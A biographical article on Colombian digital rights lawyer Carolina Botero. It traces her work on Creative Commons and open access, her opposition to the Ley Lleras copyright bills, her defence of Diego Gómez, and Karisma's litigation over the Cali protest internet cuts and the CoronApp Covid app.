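# Carolina Botero: Colombian lawyer and digital rights advocate

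## Legal training and early work on copyright and open access, to 2013

Carolina Botero Cabrera is a Colombian lawyer who works on digital rights, meaning human rights such as privacy, free expression and access to knowledge as they apply to digital technology. From 2014 to 2024 she directed Fundación Karisma, a civil society organisation in Bogotá, and she writes a column in the newspaper *El Espectador*. She is often confused in searches with Catalina Botero Marino, a former Inter-American rapporteur for freedom of expression.

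Botero took her law degree at the Universidad del Rosario in Bogotá in 1993, according to *Roadmap Colombia 2011* (2010), a work plan that Karisma filed with the licensing organisation Creative Commons. The plan also has the fullest account of her studies. She completed a master's in international law and cooperation at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in 1994 and another in business and contract law at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in 2006. Between the two degrees she was a visiting scholar at Lecce in Italy (2005–2006) and at Berkeley in California (spring 2006). Karisma described her in 2010 as a doctoral student in Barcelona who lived and worked in Bogotá. Later profiles by the Carnegie Endowment and Creative Commons, both titled *Carolina Botero*, list the two master's degrees but no doctorate.

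### Copyright, licences and open access

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes, draws or records something, without registration or a notice. Other people then need permission to copy the work, put it online, translate it or adapt it, unless a legal exception applies, such as the one for quotation. In Colombia, protection lasts for the author's life plus eighty years. Botero wrote in the slides for a 2020 talk, *Ciencia Acceso Licencias*, that everything online, including scientific work, has all rights reserved unless a notice states otherwise.

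A Creative Commons licence changes that default for a single work. The author keeps the copyright but attaches a standard public text that permits anyone to use the work in certain ways, on stated conditions, an arrangement known as "some rights reserved". Credit to the author is always a condition. The author may also forbid commercial use, forbid adaptations, or require that adaptations carry the same licence. For example, Cerlalc, a regional centre for book policy, issued its dossier on open access, *Acceso abierto* (2018), under a licence that forbids commercial use and adaptations, so readers may share the file but may not publish a translation of it.

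Open access means publishing research so that anyone can read it for free, usually with permission to reuse it. Researchers can do this by publishing in a journal that doesn't charge readers, or by depositing a copy in a university's online archive, a route specialists call the green road.

Suppose a researcher in Bogotá wants others to use her thesis on river fish, so she posts the PDF on her web page without a license. Anyone can read it, but a teacher in Cali who wants to post the second chapter on a course site has to ask her permission or rely on a legal exception that may not apply. A colleague in Brazil who wants to publish a translation also has to ask her, and after her death they would both have to find her heirs.

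Now she adds a line to the title page placing the thesis under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, the most permissive of the standard set. The teacher can post the chapter and the colleague can translate it, and even sell the translation, without writing to her, as long as they credit her and indicate what they changed. She still owns the copyright and can still act against someone who removes her name. She cannot withdraw the permission from people already relying on it, though, and she cannot license what is not hers, such as a borrowed photograph or a chapter whose rights she has signed over to a journal. If she then deposits the thesis in her university's archive, where readers find it at no cost, it is open access in the full sense. The first PDF was only free to read. (A thesis was also at the centre of the later case of Diego Gómez, a student whom Colombian prosecutors charged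 for sharing another researcher's work online.)

### Creative Commons in Colombia and the region

The Universidad del Rosario signed the first Colombian agreement with Creative Commons in 2005, and Botero became a co-leader of the project. Global Voices' *Colombia* (2006), a May report on a campaign for the licences, named her as one of the local leaders, though she was in California at the time.

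At the time, Creative Commons issued separate versions of its licences for different countries, and most of the early work was adapting them to national law. Four Colombian project leads, Botero, Andrés Umaña, Jaime Rojas and Alfredo Vargas, adapted the licences for Colombia with staff in San Francisco and Berlin. Creative Commons (2006) announced the result on 22 August 2006, with a launch in Bogotá at which Lawrence Lessig, the Stanford law professor who then chaired the organisation, was to give the main speech. Botero was the Colombian press contact. In her statement she said the idea of a commons already had a strong influence in education, science and journalism, and promised to show Colombian examples. Karisma supported the launch, and a later project page, Creative Commons (2008), lists it as a partner alongside the university. Karisma signed its own agreement on 3 September 2009.

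Her responsibilities grew on 22 July 2011, when Creative Commons (2011) hired her and Claudio Ruiz as co-managers for Latin America. They were to support the local teams, many of them volunteers, and bring the teams' experience into the organisation's policy. Within weeks she had posted a count of licence use in the region. Creative Commons publicised it in *CC license use in Latin America brief analysis* (2011) but called the method limited because it relied on the number of links to each national version that search engines reported. According to an article she wrote with Alberto Cerda on academic publishing online, the Cuban health-information journal ACIMED used Spain's version of the licence because Cuba had none. Such a count would have attributed the journal's use to Spain.

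As regional manager, she announced new teams in El Salvador, Paraguay and Uruguay. Her blog page, *Posts by carobotero*, also covers the launch of a report by Karisma, with UNESCO and Creative Commons, on whether public spending on education in Latin America could support openly licensed teaching materials. By October 2014, Luisa Guzmán and María Juliana Soto had taken over as legal and public leads in Colombia, and Karisma listed Botero in *Roadmap Colombia 2014* (2014) under "honoris causa". She later sat on the Creative Commons board.

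The article with Cerda is the clearest piece of her early writing on open access. Global Voices' *Latin America* (2011) reprinted a passage in which Botero and Cerda counted eleven Latin American countries that had adopted the licences or were adapting them, nine of them with their own texts. They used ACIMED to argue that a journal need not wait for its country to join, since it could use another country's licence. Much of her work in these years gave similar legal answers to practical problems. While consulting for libraries and archives, Karisma had found what it called "important misunderstandings" about what "open" means. It did not specify them, but treating an archive of unlicensed PDFs as open is a likely example. Karisma's *Roadmap Colombia 2012* (2012) made Botero responsible for helping academic institutions adopt open access.

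She was blunter in her columns and talks. In *El Espectador* she wrote that the societies that collect royalties for authors needed "extreme reconstructive surgery" throughout the world, and complained that it had taken scandals over their lack of transparency to force a discussion that the societies or governments should have begun. In another column she discussed a Social Science Research Council report that attributed piracy in poorer countries largely to prices set for richer ones. In a May 2013 slide talk, Botero Cabrera (2013) asked how the commons could become the rule and enclosure the exception. Her premise was that control of knowledge is power, and that people resist sharing it for fear of losing that power. Making the commons the rule would go well beyond the licences, which leave copyright law unchanged and work only where an author chooses to use one.

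### First years at Karisma

In the farewell letter printed in Fundación Karisma's (2024) annual report, Botero wrote that she had spent fourteen years at the organisation, ten of them as director, which puts her arrival in 2009 or 2010. She called herself one of its founders but gave most of the credit for its creation to her father, Héctor Botero, an engineer who had worked on educational software. Karisma told Creative Commons in 2010 that he and other relatives had started it at the end of the 1990s, but it later gave the founding year as 2003, and it celebrated its twentieth anniversary in 2023. Botero had ties to Karisma before those fourteen years, since the organisation said that its connection with her was the reason it had supported Creative Commons from the outset.

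The small, local organisation she joined worked on technology in education. By December 2010 she headed its Law, Internet and Society group, which ran the Creative Commons project. Her colleagues on the project included Soto, a journalist, and Andrea Sánchez, a law student whose thesis covered open access policies in Colombia's national digital library. Botero had advised universities, the Ministry of Agriculture and Bogotá's telephone company, and much of the group's work was similarly practical. It ran workshops in which teachers learned copyright by working through their own course materials, and took one workshop to an international meeting on open courseware in Vietnam. According to its 2010 plan, the group was also "broadening the scope" towards research and activism on copyright policy. Government action four months later made that work more urgent.

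### The "Ley Lleras" bills

Colombia's free trade agreement with the United States, signed in 2006, required Colombia to give internet companies a legal incentive to help remove infringing material and to forbid people to break the digital locks on protected works. Carlos Cortés Castillo, a consultant to Karisma, explained in *Mirar hacia el norte es mirar hacia atrás* that only Colombia needed to legislate, because the United States already had both rules in its 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Colombian government pursued the two requirements in separate bills. Internet users called the first "Ley Lleras", after the interior minister, Germán Vargas Lleras, and the second "Ley Lleras 2.0".

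Vargas Lleras filed the first, bill 241, on 4 April 2011, accompanied by singers and actors. Sixteen of its nineteen articles set up a procedure for taking material off the internet without a judge. Under this procedure, a company that believes it owns a song or a film clip notifies the service that hosts it. The service must remove the material at once to escape liability for what its user did. The user hears of the removal afterwards and can file a sworn objection. If the company then does not produce a court order within a "reasonable" time, the service puts the material back. In *El debate pendiente en Colombia sobre la protección de derechos de autor*, Cortés Castillo described a journalist who uses a few seconds of television news in a critical documentary about a mayor. The broadcaster sends a notice and the documentary is removed, although her use of the footage may be legal. Senators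 later fixed the waiting time at fourteen days and required earlier notice to the user, who still could not prevent the removal. Judges would also have gained the power to cut off a repeat infringer's internet connection. The prison terms the minister talked about in public were already in the penal code.

The bill's defenders based their legal case on the trade agreement and their emotional appeal on the livelihood of artists. At a public forum in the Senate on 4 May 2011, the producer Paula Jaramillo stacked the reels of a feature film on the table and held up a pirated disc of it, and the songwriter José Gaviria told the senators that taking what is not ours has always been called stealing. The government added industry estimates, including one that 55 per cent of the software in use in Colombia in 2010 was illegal. Cortés Castillo objected that the figures came from interested parties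 and that none dealt directly with internet piracy.

Botero spoke at the same forum for Karisma. She agreed with the lawyer Lorenzo Villegas that removal without a judge's involvement endangered free expression and due process, and that the trade agreement did not require it. Representatives of Google, Yahoo and Telefónica took a similar position. She also argued that the distinction between authors and users no longer held, because "on the internet we are all creators", and rejected framing the debate as a choice between artists and pirates. She told the senators that copyright was important, but as a complete system of permissions as well as controls, with a place for legal exceptions and the public domain.

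Cortés Castillo, who was on Botero's side, thought the argument about a new creative culture misfired because many senators barely knew how the internet worked and because it let the sponsors reply that their critics simply wanted everything for free. The bill's rapporteurs did not take up her point about copyright as a whole system. The committee passed the bill by seven votes to three on 14 June 2011.

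Five months later, on 16 November, the full Senate shelved the bill in a couple of minutes. Roy Barreras, who in June had accused opponents of defending piracy, told the press that he would commit himself to defending free expression online (Ámbito Jurídico, 2011). The constitutional objection had been raised in May and had not changed his position then, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cortés Castillo gave more weight to the anger of internet users, organised in a coalition named RedPaTodos, and to a quarrel between two parts of the government.

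The second bill, number 201 of 2012, made it unlawful to break a digital lock even if no infringement followed, gave works owned by companies seventy years of protection, and extended copyright to temporary electronic copies, such as those a computer makes when it plays a video. It did not address takedowns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, warned that someone who copied a CD for a friend could go to prison. That warning may be overstated, since the criminal article exempted acts allowed by existing exceptions. The complaint about locks was stronger. According to a letter from nearly seventy specialists, the trade agreement penalized only the breaking of locks on access to a work, while the bill also covered locks on its use, such as one that stops the buyer of an e-book from downloading it.

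The government again cited the agreement, whose terms it presented as clear and precise, and it wanted the law in place before President Obama arrived for a summit in mid-April. Botero objected to the haste and to the bill's omissions. She wrote that the United States should not use the agreement to press small countries into new copyright rules "without proper analysis", and should instead press for laws that also provided for disabled people, education, libraries and users. Colombia's Congress passed the bill and the country's president signed it within eighteen days. Botero told Sean Flynn, whose programme at American University had organised the specialists' letter, that the critics had turned a vote of a few minutes into one of many hours and that the opposition had offered amendments based on their comments, but Congress disregarded them all.

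The law lasted nine months. On 23 January 2013 the Constitutional Court struck down the whole law for a procedural reason unrelated to Botero's objections. The committees for foreign affairs and trade had held the first debate on the bill, but intellectual property bills belong to a different pair of committees. Two judges dissented, holding that either pair could debate a law to carry out a trade agreement. The Court explained in *Comunicado No. 01* (2013) that, having found this defect, it did not examine the other charges. The provisions on digital locks and longer copyright terms therefore remained constitutionally untested when the government filed a similar text that May. Colombia was also still obliged to the United States to adopt a takedown procedure. Botero moderated the session on that procedure at a conference that year, with an adviser from the trade ministry on her panel, according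 to the programme published by Fundación Karisma (2013).

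## Director of Karisma: the change to digital rights and the Diego Gómez case, 2014 to 2018

Botero took over Karisma from her father in 2014. Its formal mandate was still education through technology, according to her farewell letter in Fundación Karisma's annual report, but her own group there had already spent three years opposing copyright bills. She changed the mission to digital rights, which partly brought it into line with that work. She also set out to enlarge Karisma and give it a regional and international voice. Her father guided her through the change and still sat on the board in 2023.

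Karisma kept some of its educational work. In 2016 it absorbed Kimera, a project that had produced educational multimedia between 1985 and 2006, and began installing local networks in schools in indigenous communities so that pupils with little or no internet access could use materials in their own language. This account comes from *Fundación Karisma*, a December 2023 profile by Artists at Risk Connection.

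Accounts of who founded Karisma differ. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called Botero the founder in its report on the 2024 ceremony where it gave her an award. In its earlier announcement of the award, EFF (2024) credited her only with transforming an organisation that dated from 2003. In her own letter, Botero gives her father most of the credit. The letter is better evidence than either EFF account, since she knew the facts and had no reason to play down her part. The late 1990s date that Karisma once gave probably refers to its informal beginnings, and 2003 to the foundation itself.

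### The thesis and the charge

The longest legal case of these years reached Botero in 2013, before she was director. Diego Gómez Hoyos had studied biology at the University of Quindío, in Colombia's coffee region. The university had no specialist in amphibians and reptiles, so he and other students formed a study group and taught themselves. Because the library was small, they asked people travelling to Bogotá to copy chapters for them.

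In a Facebook group, Gómez found a 2006 master's thesis that helped identify the amphibians he was seeing in the field. The download link was due to expire, so he uploaded the file to Scribd, a document-sharing site, credited the author and sent the new link to his group. *Sharing is Not a Crime*, a 2018 Radio Ambulante podcast episode that gives the fullest account of the case, dates the upload to 2009. But Gómez wrote in July 2014 that it had happened three years earlier, and most reports agree on 2011.

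The author, Andrés Acosta Galvis, is a salamander specialist who later curated the amphibian collection at the Humboldt Institute, a Colombian research centre. He found the copy and filed a criminal complaint. Gómez had just begun a master's degree in Costa Rica when his father called to say that prosecutors were investigating him. Gómez told Catanzaro that he deleted the file, according to *Biology Student Faces Jail Time for Publishing Scientist's Thesis on Scribd*, a news report from August 2014.

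Article 271 of Colombia's penal code punishes anyone who copies a literary or scientific work, or distributes copies of it, without the owner's prior and express permission, unless a legal exception applies. The penalty is four to eight years in prison plus a fine of 26.66 to 1,000 monthly minimum wages. Because that range is so wide, Radio Ambulante's figure of about US$7,000 and the US$327,000 reported by IFEX, a network of free expression groups, can both be right.

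Prosecutors charged Gómez in December 2013, according to Botero Cabrera's talk *Compartir no es un delito* (2017), although its printed summary wrongly credits him with writing the thesis. Karisma's statements often date the case from 2014, when the hearings began. The earlier date fits the deadline of December 2017, after which the case would have lapsed. In Colombia, the limitation period restarts at the charge and lasts half the maximum sentence, so it was four years in this case.

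### Defence and campaign

Gómez remembered hearing Botero talk about copyright at an exhibition and wrote to her. She told Radio Ambulante that she had been saying since 2006 that Colombian criminal law was unfair and that innocent people would get caught up in it. Colombia tightened its copyright law that year to meet the terms of its trade agreement with the United States. Botero offered to help Gómez without charge, partly from a sense of duty and partly because the case served Karisma's aims.

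Botero did much of the early defence work herself. She recruited a friend, a lawyer who was interested in copyright but knew little criminal law. After the first trial hearing, on 30 May 2014, he told her they needed a criminal lawyer. Neither Gómez nor Karisma could afford one, so Botero's team obtained US$2,000 from the Web Foundation, which works to widen internet access. She then suggested offering the money to Acosta to settle the case. Acosta's lawyer refused and said the damage was far greater.

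In June she proposed a public campaign, because a full trial would need money and outside support. Karisma ran the campaign, which began on 14 July 2014 under the name "Compartir no es delito" ("Sharing is not a crime"). María Juliana Soto, who had worked with Botero on Creative Commons, put more hours into it than anyone else. Gómez told his story in the first person on a blog. Soto gave him a short list of points to repeat and told him always to finish with the slogan. She knew the slogan was open to challenge because the penal code appeared to make such sharing a crime, but she kept it because it stated the problem bluntly.

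Botero wrote a newspaper column in the first week. *Newsweek* covered the case on 7 August and *The Guardian* about ten days later. Karisma's petition had 4,442 signatures when Fog reported on the case for the science news site SciDev.Net. Much of the later pressure came from international groups. In an open letter, Gómez Hoyos thanked EFF, Creative Commons, the Internet Archive and others for joining a wider campaign for open access.

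### The rulings

The trial was slow because judges went on strike, the court changed judges, and lawyers left and had to be replaced. Gómez did not testify until February 2016. He said that he had shared the thesis to learn, that scientists routinely share papers, and that he had earned nothing from the upload.

On 24 May 2017 the judge of Bogotá's Criminal Circuit Court No. 49 acquitted Gómez, at a hearing where Botero and the lawyers had expected only closing arguments. In the written judgment, the judge gave weight to the fact that Gómez had received no money for uploading the document. The acquittal was appealed within days. Creative Commons first reported that the prosecutor had appealed, but Creative Commons (2017) later named the author's lawyer, and Radio Ambulante also says the complainant appealed. Karisma turned to crowdfunding to cover the legal fees, Gómez's travel from Costa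 Rica and a published study of the case.

Bogotá's Superior Tribunal upheld the acquittal on 21 November 2017. Castiblanco Carrasco, Chenou and Maggiorelli (2022), who worked from the judgments, give this date in *Uso legítimo y prácticas de acceso al conocimiento científico en Colombia*. Press reports usually give 4 December, when Karisma announced the result.

The appeal judges accepted that Gómez had shared someone else's scientific document without permission, but found that he had not sought profit or meant to harm the work or its owner's economic interests. The offence requires those intentions, so his conduct fell outside its definition. Castiblanco and colleagues point out that the judges used the campaign's verb, "share", and read the ruling as supporting the slogan. It supports the slogan only in part, because the judges did not say that a student may post a thesis without permission,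 only that doing so without seeking profit or intending harm is not this crime.

### The case for the author and Botero's argument

Acosta said that he had authorised only the Universidad Nacional, where he took his degree, to distribute the thesis, so readers had to go to its library in Bogotá. Wilson Ríos, an intellectual property lawyer whom Fog interviewed, agreed that Gómez's mistake was failing to ask permission: "This is the law in Colombia." One basis for requiring permission is Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects an author's interests in a scientific work as well as everyone's right to share in scientific progress. An author may also want control for reasons other than money, such as a plan to publish from the thesis. Acosta declined to comment to Fog while the case was open, and later declined an interview with Radio Ambulante, whose producer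 had worked at Karisma. His side is therefore known mainly through the complaint and people who opposed it.

His second claim was that Gómez made money from each download. The suspicion was understandable, because Scribd had begun asking readers to pay US$5 or upload a document of their own to download files. But Gómez's lawyer, Germán Realpe Delgado, said Scribd had confirmed to him that Gómez earned nothing. The claim of serious damage also looks weak, because an investigator found that someone Acosta thanked in the thesis for editing the manuscript had posted two copies in the same Facebook group.

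Botero's main point was about the use of criminal law, and she did not argue that authors should have no say. She told Catanzaro that copying a work without permission was not enough for a criminal trial and that "it should have been done for profit". Article 271 states no such condition, but the Supreme Court had already read one into it on 30 April 2008, in a case about copied recordings. According to a summary by Cerlalc, the court held that the offender must seek profit and intend to damage the owner's economic interests.

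Gómez therefore had a better defence than most of the publicity suggested, and was never likely to get eight years in prison. Yet the precedent did not stop prosecutors from charging him or spare him more than three years of hearings. He told Radio Ambulante that at times he would have preferred a guilty verdict to the waiting. His experience supports Botero's older complaint about innocent people caught up in the process better than it supports the slogan. The Supreme Court took a similar line in 2023, when it acquitted a man whom courts in Cartagena had convicted of the same offence. It found that his conduct had not caused the harm that the offence requires.

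She also used the case to argue for open access. In a 2016 interview she called it a "novela criolla", a home-grown soap opera, in which a Colombian researcher working partly with public money wrote a text on a Colombian subject and a Colombian student shared it. In an October 2017 column she wrote that open access would keep academics from becoming criminals through everyday sharing. If the thesis had carried an open licence from the start, there would have been no case. But open access depends on authors and institutions adopting it, and it doesn't help with older library works that have all rights reserved. After the first acquittal, EFF said that researchers would still need to use other copyrighted material even if all research were open.

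For that reason Karisma also wanted a broader exception in copyright law. Luisa Fernanda Guzmán, one of its lawyers, told Fog that Colombia's exceptions dated from 1982 and 1993 and proposed an open clause modelled on fair use, the US rule that lets courts excuse unlicensed uses case by case. Such a clause might not have protected Gómez. US courts consider how much of a work someone has used and how that use affects its market, and he had posted an entire thesis where anyone could read it. But his educational purpose and the small market for a thesis would have counted in his favour.

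### The 2018 copyright law

The government was preparing another copyright reform while the appeal was pending. Its copyright office called Karisma and others to a meeting on 2 October 2017 to present the draft. Botero published her first impressions under the title "La Ley Lleras continúa", linking the draft to the bills she had opposed since 2011. In its formal comments, Karisma said civil society should reject any reform that lacked an open fair use clause and a longer list of exceptions. On 15 December dozens of academics signed an open letter that used the Gómez case to ask for changes.

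The last substantive article of Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 1915 de 2018* (2018), dated 12 July, adds a paragraph to Article 271 of the penal code. Copying a work by computer is now punishable only when the person seeks a direct or indirect economic benefit or copies on a commercial scale. A student in Gómez's position could cite the code itself instead of relying on how judges had interpreted it. The word "indirect" leaves some room for dispute, since a site like Scribd may reward an upload with access to other files.

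In other respects the law fell short of Karisma's demands. It has no open fair use clause. The new exceptions cover uses such as parody, library lending, and photocopying for teaching, but none allows a student to post a thesis online. Castiblanco and colleagues mention an exception for researchers acting in good faith, but it is for specialists who bypass a digital lock to look for flaws in encryption. The law also brought back much of what the Constitutional Court had struck down in 2013, including the longer protection for companies' works and the rule against breaking digital locks. Congress softened that rule for locks that restrict how people use a work. A buyer may now break one if a legal exception covers the intended use, or to make a single private copy of a literary or scientific work.

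### Privacy, free expression and K+Lab

Karisma's work on copyright had already involved it in other rights. The takedown procedure of 2011 raised questions of free expression as much as of copyright, and enforcing copyright online raises questions of privacy because it means identifying whoever uploaded the material. Botero also had a personal reason to care about surveillance, since EFF says her opposition to the 2011 bill made her a target of government surveillance, though it does not name the agency or describe what was done.

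In her letter, Botero described a challenge she had taken on as director, which was to widen Karisma's work from access to knowledge to include privacy and free expression. The work grew to cover security, connectivity and political participation as well. Karisma took these subjects to UNESCO and the World Intellectual Property Organization, and to the OECD through its civil society committee. By 2023 Karisma had four programmes, including the democratisation of knowledge and culture, where Botero had started. The other three dealt with civic participation, social inclusion, and autonomy and dignity, the last of which covers people's control over their data.

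Karisma also needed technical staff who could tell whether a phone was infected. In 2017 it opened K+Lab, a laboratory for digital security and privacy, which Artists at Risk Connection calls the first in Colombia designed by and for civil society. Human rights defenders and journalists can bring in their devices, and specialists check whether someone has broken into them or is using them for surveillance. The lab gives particular attention to "social leaders", the people who defend land, culture and the environment in rural and indigenous communities, often in areas of armed conflict. Neither the profile nor Botero's letter describes an individual inspection or what it found. Botero wrote in the letter that "we" created the lab, crediting the organisation rather than herself alone.

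Karisma's annual report for 2023 lists two security and privacy experts, a workshop coordinator and an assistant for the lab. That year, Karisma helped human rights organisations deal with security incidents and trained journalists, migrants and deaf people to protect themselves online. It also studied how a cyberattack on Sanitas, a Colombian health insurer, affected women who care for others.

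## Protests, the pandemic and international work, 2019 to 2023

On 4 April 2019 Botero accepted the Freedom of Expression Award for digital activism in London on behalf of Karisma. Index on Censorship, a British campaigning organisation, gives the award each year. Karisma was the only nominee from Latin America and the Caribbean. According to Karisma, the other finalists in its category were Mohammed Al-Maskati, from the Middle East, and SFLC.in, from India. Winners also became Index fellows for a year, with an intensive week in London followed by training in advocacy and communication.

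Index on Censorship gave the prize mainly for Alerta Machitroll, a humorous online tool that Karisma had launched in 2015 to counter the abuse of women. Users upload a screenshot of an abusive message, mark it with a stamp such as "incurable machitroll" or "recoverable machitroll", and post it with a joke, such as advice that the troll drink a herbal infusion before bed and wear something pastel. The stamps give women a way to respond without reliving the attack and show others how common such messages are, though they don't remove the abuse or stop its author. Index also cited the campaign for Diego Gómez.

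In her acceptance speech, Botero traced the tool to Karisma's work with a group of women journalists. She said people often underestimated online harassment, and that Karisma worried most about how many of the journalists preferred to censor themselves. Society lost as well, because fewer kinds of voices took part in public debate. She also warned that repressive regulation was often a response to fear, and said Karisma looked for solutions that strengthened free expression. Curbing harassment and protecting free expression can conflict, since a rule that removes abuse also restricts someone's speech. The stamps avoid this conflict because they counter speech with more speech, but they are little help against a serious threat. Botero also told the audience that two judges in the Gómez case had concluded that sharing is characteristic of science, but the appeal court had acquitted him on a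 different ground.

Index interviewed her that October about Karisma's work since the award. The headline quoted Karisma's view that the tension around free speech and social media was "one of the big issues of our time". *Content Moderation and Local Stakeholders in Colombia* (Botero Cabrera, Moreno Arocha and Díaz, 2024) describes her later research with the free expression group ARTICLE 19 on how platforms remove and rank posts. The project explored whether Colombian civil society organisations and independent media could form a coalition to deal with problems in content moderation.

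### Internet cuts during the Cali protests

Botero wrote in her farewell letter that the protests of 2019 to 2021 and the pandemic had marked her. The protest case she took to court arose from the national strike that began on 28 April 2021, after President Iván Duque's government proposed a tax reform. Cali had some of the worst clashes, and the government sent soldiers to patrol the city with the police. Protesters used social media to organise and to publish videos of police violence.

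On the afternoon of 4 May, parts of Cali lost their internet connection until the next morning. NetBlocks, a British organisation that monitors connectivity, measured falls of up to 25 per cent from the usual level on fixed and mobile networks. Its method can show that many connections have dropped, but not exactly where the fault is or who caused it.

The ministry for information and communications technologies, citing the internet companies, said that vandals had damaged an underground line, about 7,000 subscribers had lost their fibre-optic service, and repair crews could not get through. Many protesters suspected the security forces. According to a 2019 army supply contract and the police's own accounts, both forces had signal jammers, which transmit noise on phone frequencies so that nearby phones cannot pick up the network. Reporters from Canal 2, a local outlet, said that on 7 and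 10 May they lost their signal about a block from riot police vehicles and recovered it when they moved away.

The reporters' account fits a jammer, whose effect weakens with distance. But a jammer cannot interrupt a fibre-optic line, so it would not explain the losses on fixed connections. The official account had gaps too. The ministry also blamed a power cut at a network node near a vandalised petrol station, but that failure began on the evening of 5 May, after the outage NetBlocks measured had ended. Fundación Karisma (2022) noted that people had reported cuts in Aguablanca and Siloé, two districts with heavy fighting. The location of these reports fits either explanation, because the fighting brought in security forces and also damaged the network.

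On 13 May Botero, as Karisma's director, filed a *tutela*, a fast court procedure for protecting constitutional rights. Her fellow plaintiffs were the heads of El Veinte and the Fundación para la Libertad de Prensa, which both defend free expression, and of the internet centre at the Universidad del Rosario. They wanted the defence ministry, the army and the police to state whether their agents had interfered with the internet, and on what legal basis, but did not ask the judges to declare that the state had cut it. They also asked for an official report on the causes, a protocol to guarantee internet access during protests, and an order against using jammers to restrict it.

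While the case was pending, Botero wrote to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which was about to visit Colombia, and asked it to examine digital rights in the protests. Fundación Karisma (2021) published her letter, dated 3 June, with the support of five other organisations. Among other things, she complained that the authorities were using the label "digital terrorism" to criminalise people who organised protests online. In its July report, the Commission noted that the state had acknowledged 21,675 hours of "cyberpatrolling", the monitoring of what people post online. It also recorded reports of jamming and of the blocking of two web addresses with information about the protests.

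She was more direct in a report that September. Parra and Botero (2021) titled a chapter "El Estado le mete mano a internet", roughly "The state gets its hands on the internet", although they began it by warning that internet cuts are a complex subject. The evidence about the Cali outage did not fully support that title.

Two courts in Cali rejected the *tutela* in 2021. The Constitutional Court reversed their decisions on 20 September 2023, after another judge's draft had failed to win a majority. In *Sentencia T-372 de 2023*, the Court could not be certain whether the security forces had deliberately disrupted the service, but it held that the government had violated freedom of expression, assembly and association by not giving citizens and journalists timely and truthful information. The ICT ministry had repeated the companies' reports without a technical investigation, and the authorities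 had said nothing about jammers until the case reached the Constitutional Court. The Court ordered a public answer within five days and a formal investigation within six months. Investigators had to establish how many jammers the security forces had, what their range was and whether anyone had used them in Cali.

The ICT ministry responded to the Court in March 2024, reporting that its inspectors had confirmed failures between 3 and 10 May (De la Hoz Valle, 2024, *Informe cumplimiento sentencia T-372 de 2023*). The inspectors attributed the failures to power cuts, vandalism and public disorder, found no information about improper use of jammers, and closed the inquiry. They had again relied on the companies' explanations, a practice the Court had criticised in the 2021 press statements. The ministry's letter does not give the number of jammers or their range. The ministry did publish a draft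 rule forbidding state bodies from using jammers in ways that limit free expression, assembly or association during protests.

The plaintiffs had therefore won a right to an explanation, but not a full one. Karisma had also tried to get information about surveillance equipment from a company that supplied the state. The company deleted what it had published, and Karisma lost a *tutela* against it in two courts.

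### CoronApp

Colombia recorded its first case of Covid-19 on 6 March 2020, and Duque announced a phone app, CoronApp, the next day. The National Institute of Health ran it with technical support from the National Digital Agency. Users registered and reported their symptoms so that health authorities could find possible cases. Later, the app could also detect nearby phones by Bluetooth, to trace chains of infection, and produce a code that officials could scan to check whether someone had permission to be out during lockdown.

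Karisma began testing the app that month, the kind of work it had opened K+Lab to do. Its specialists registered fictitious users and recorded what the phone sent. They published the results in *CoronApp_Colombia application technical analysis* (2020), under Karisma's name alone. Early versions sent registration data, including the user's name, document number and password, without encryption, so anyone who intercepted the traffic could read it. The app also regularly sent the phone's location unencrypted.

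A more serious flaw was that CoronApp's server answered some requests for users' data without requiring a token, a piece of code that proves who is making the request. An attacker might have used this flaw to copy the records of large numbers of people. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, reviewed the diagnosis and agreed with it.

Karisma also objected to how much data the app could collect. Its permissions rose from 14 to 19 between versions and covered the phone's contacts, its location, and nearby wifi networks and Bluetooth devices. The registration and health forms asked for ethnic origin as well as symptoms. The National Digital Agency replied that it needed the location, wifi and Bluetooth data to find people with symptoms and anyone who had been close to them. That was a legitimate purpose in an epidemic, but it did not explain why the app needed users' contacts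 or why it contained trackers that connected to Facebook.

Karisma sent its findings to the government before publishing them on 17 April, and left out details that could help an attacker. By then the developers had encrypted the transfers, apparently repaired the server, and removed the Facebook trackers and the app's access to contacts. They had also reduced the registration form to names, identity document and phone numbers. The app still asked for 16 permissions, including location, wifi and Bluetooth. The changes were a practical success for Karisma but did not settle whether the state could require people to use the app.

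In October 2020, airport staff began refusing entry to passengers who had not downloaded the app. Four women brought a *tutela* in November. They included Juanita Goebertus, a member of Congress, and Claudia Julieta Duque, a journalist whose communications the state had illegally intercepted. They sued in their own names, and Karisma published the court papers. According to the appeal (Fundación Karisma, 2021), staff in Bogotá made Duque download the app on 6 December. The women argued that nobody had shown how a compulsory download protected public health, and that less intrusive measures were available. The National Institute of Health answered that the app was voluntary, as its terms stated. The health ministry told the court that institutions designed their own safety protocols.

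By the time the Constitutional Court decided the case in *Sentencia T-143 de 2022* (2022), passengers could fly without the app. The Court declared the claim moot but criticised an unjustified delay in deleting personal data. Access Now, which had filed a brief against compulsory use of the app, had expected the ruling to set a precedent for invasive technology in the public sector, but a moot case was poorly suited to setting one.

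Three years later, CoronApp led to a wider ruling in a case brought by Juan Carlos Upegui, not Karisma. The authorities had refused to give him the app's source code, the instructions that determine what it does. In *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025), the Constitutional Court held that the refusal violated the right to public information because it prevented him and society from scrutinising the app. Colombia's inspector general and ombudsman followed the ruling with *Estándares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado* (2025), a directive on transparency in the algorithms that the state uses. Karisma's testers had found serious flaws from outside, but could not establish why the developers had added a code library for connecting phones directly to one another. Access to the developers' source code and records would have made such questions easier to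 answer.

### International bodies and regional networks

Botero took Karisma's work to international bodies including the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that Colombia joined in 2020. Its members agree on policy standards, many of them non-binding, on subjects such as privacy and AI. Civil society organisations cannot vote there, but they advise on digital policy through a council called CSISAC. The biography in the report by Botero Cabrera and colleagues lists her as a member of the council. She did not mention any specific OECD decision that Karisma had changed in her farewell letter.

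Botero's work with UNESCO, on open science, was closer to her early interests. Open science extends open access from publications to data, software and research methods. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation with an office in Bogotá, lists her as a member of the advisory council for UNESCO's recommendation on the subject, which gives governments a common but non-binding standard. UNESCO prepared the text in 2020 and 2021 and adopted it in November 2021, so she probably served during those years. The foundation's profile also lists her seat on the board of Creative Commons, where she had been a regional manager a decade earlier. She was on that board in 2024, and her time there may well have overlapped with her UNESCO role.

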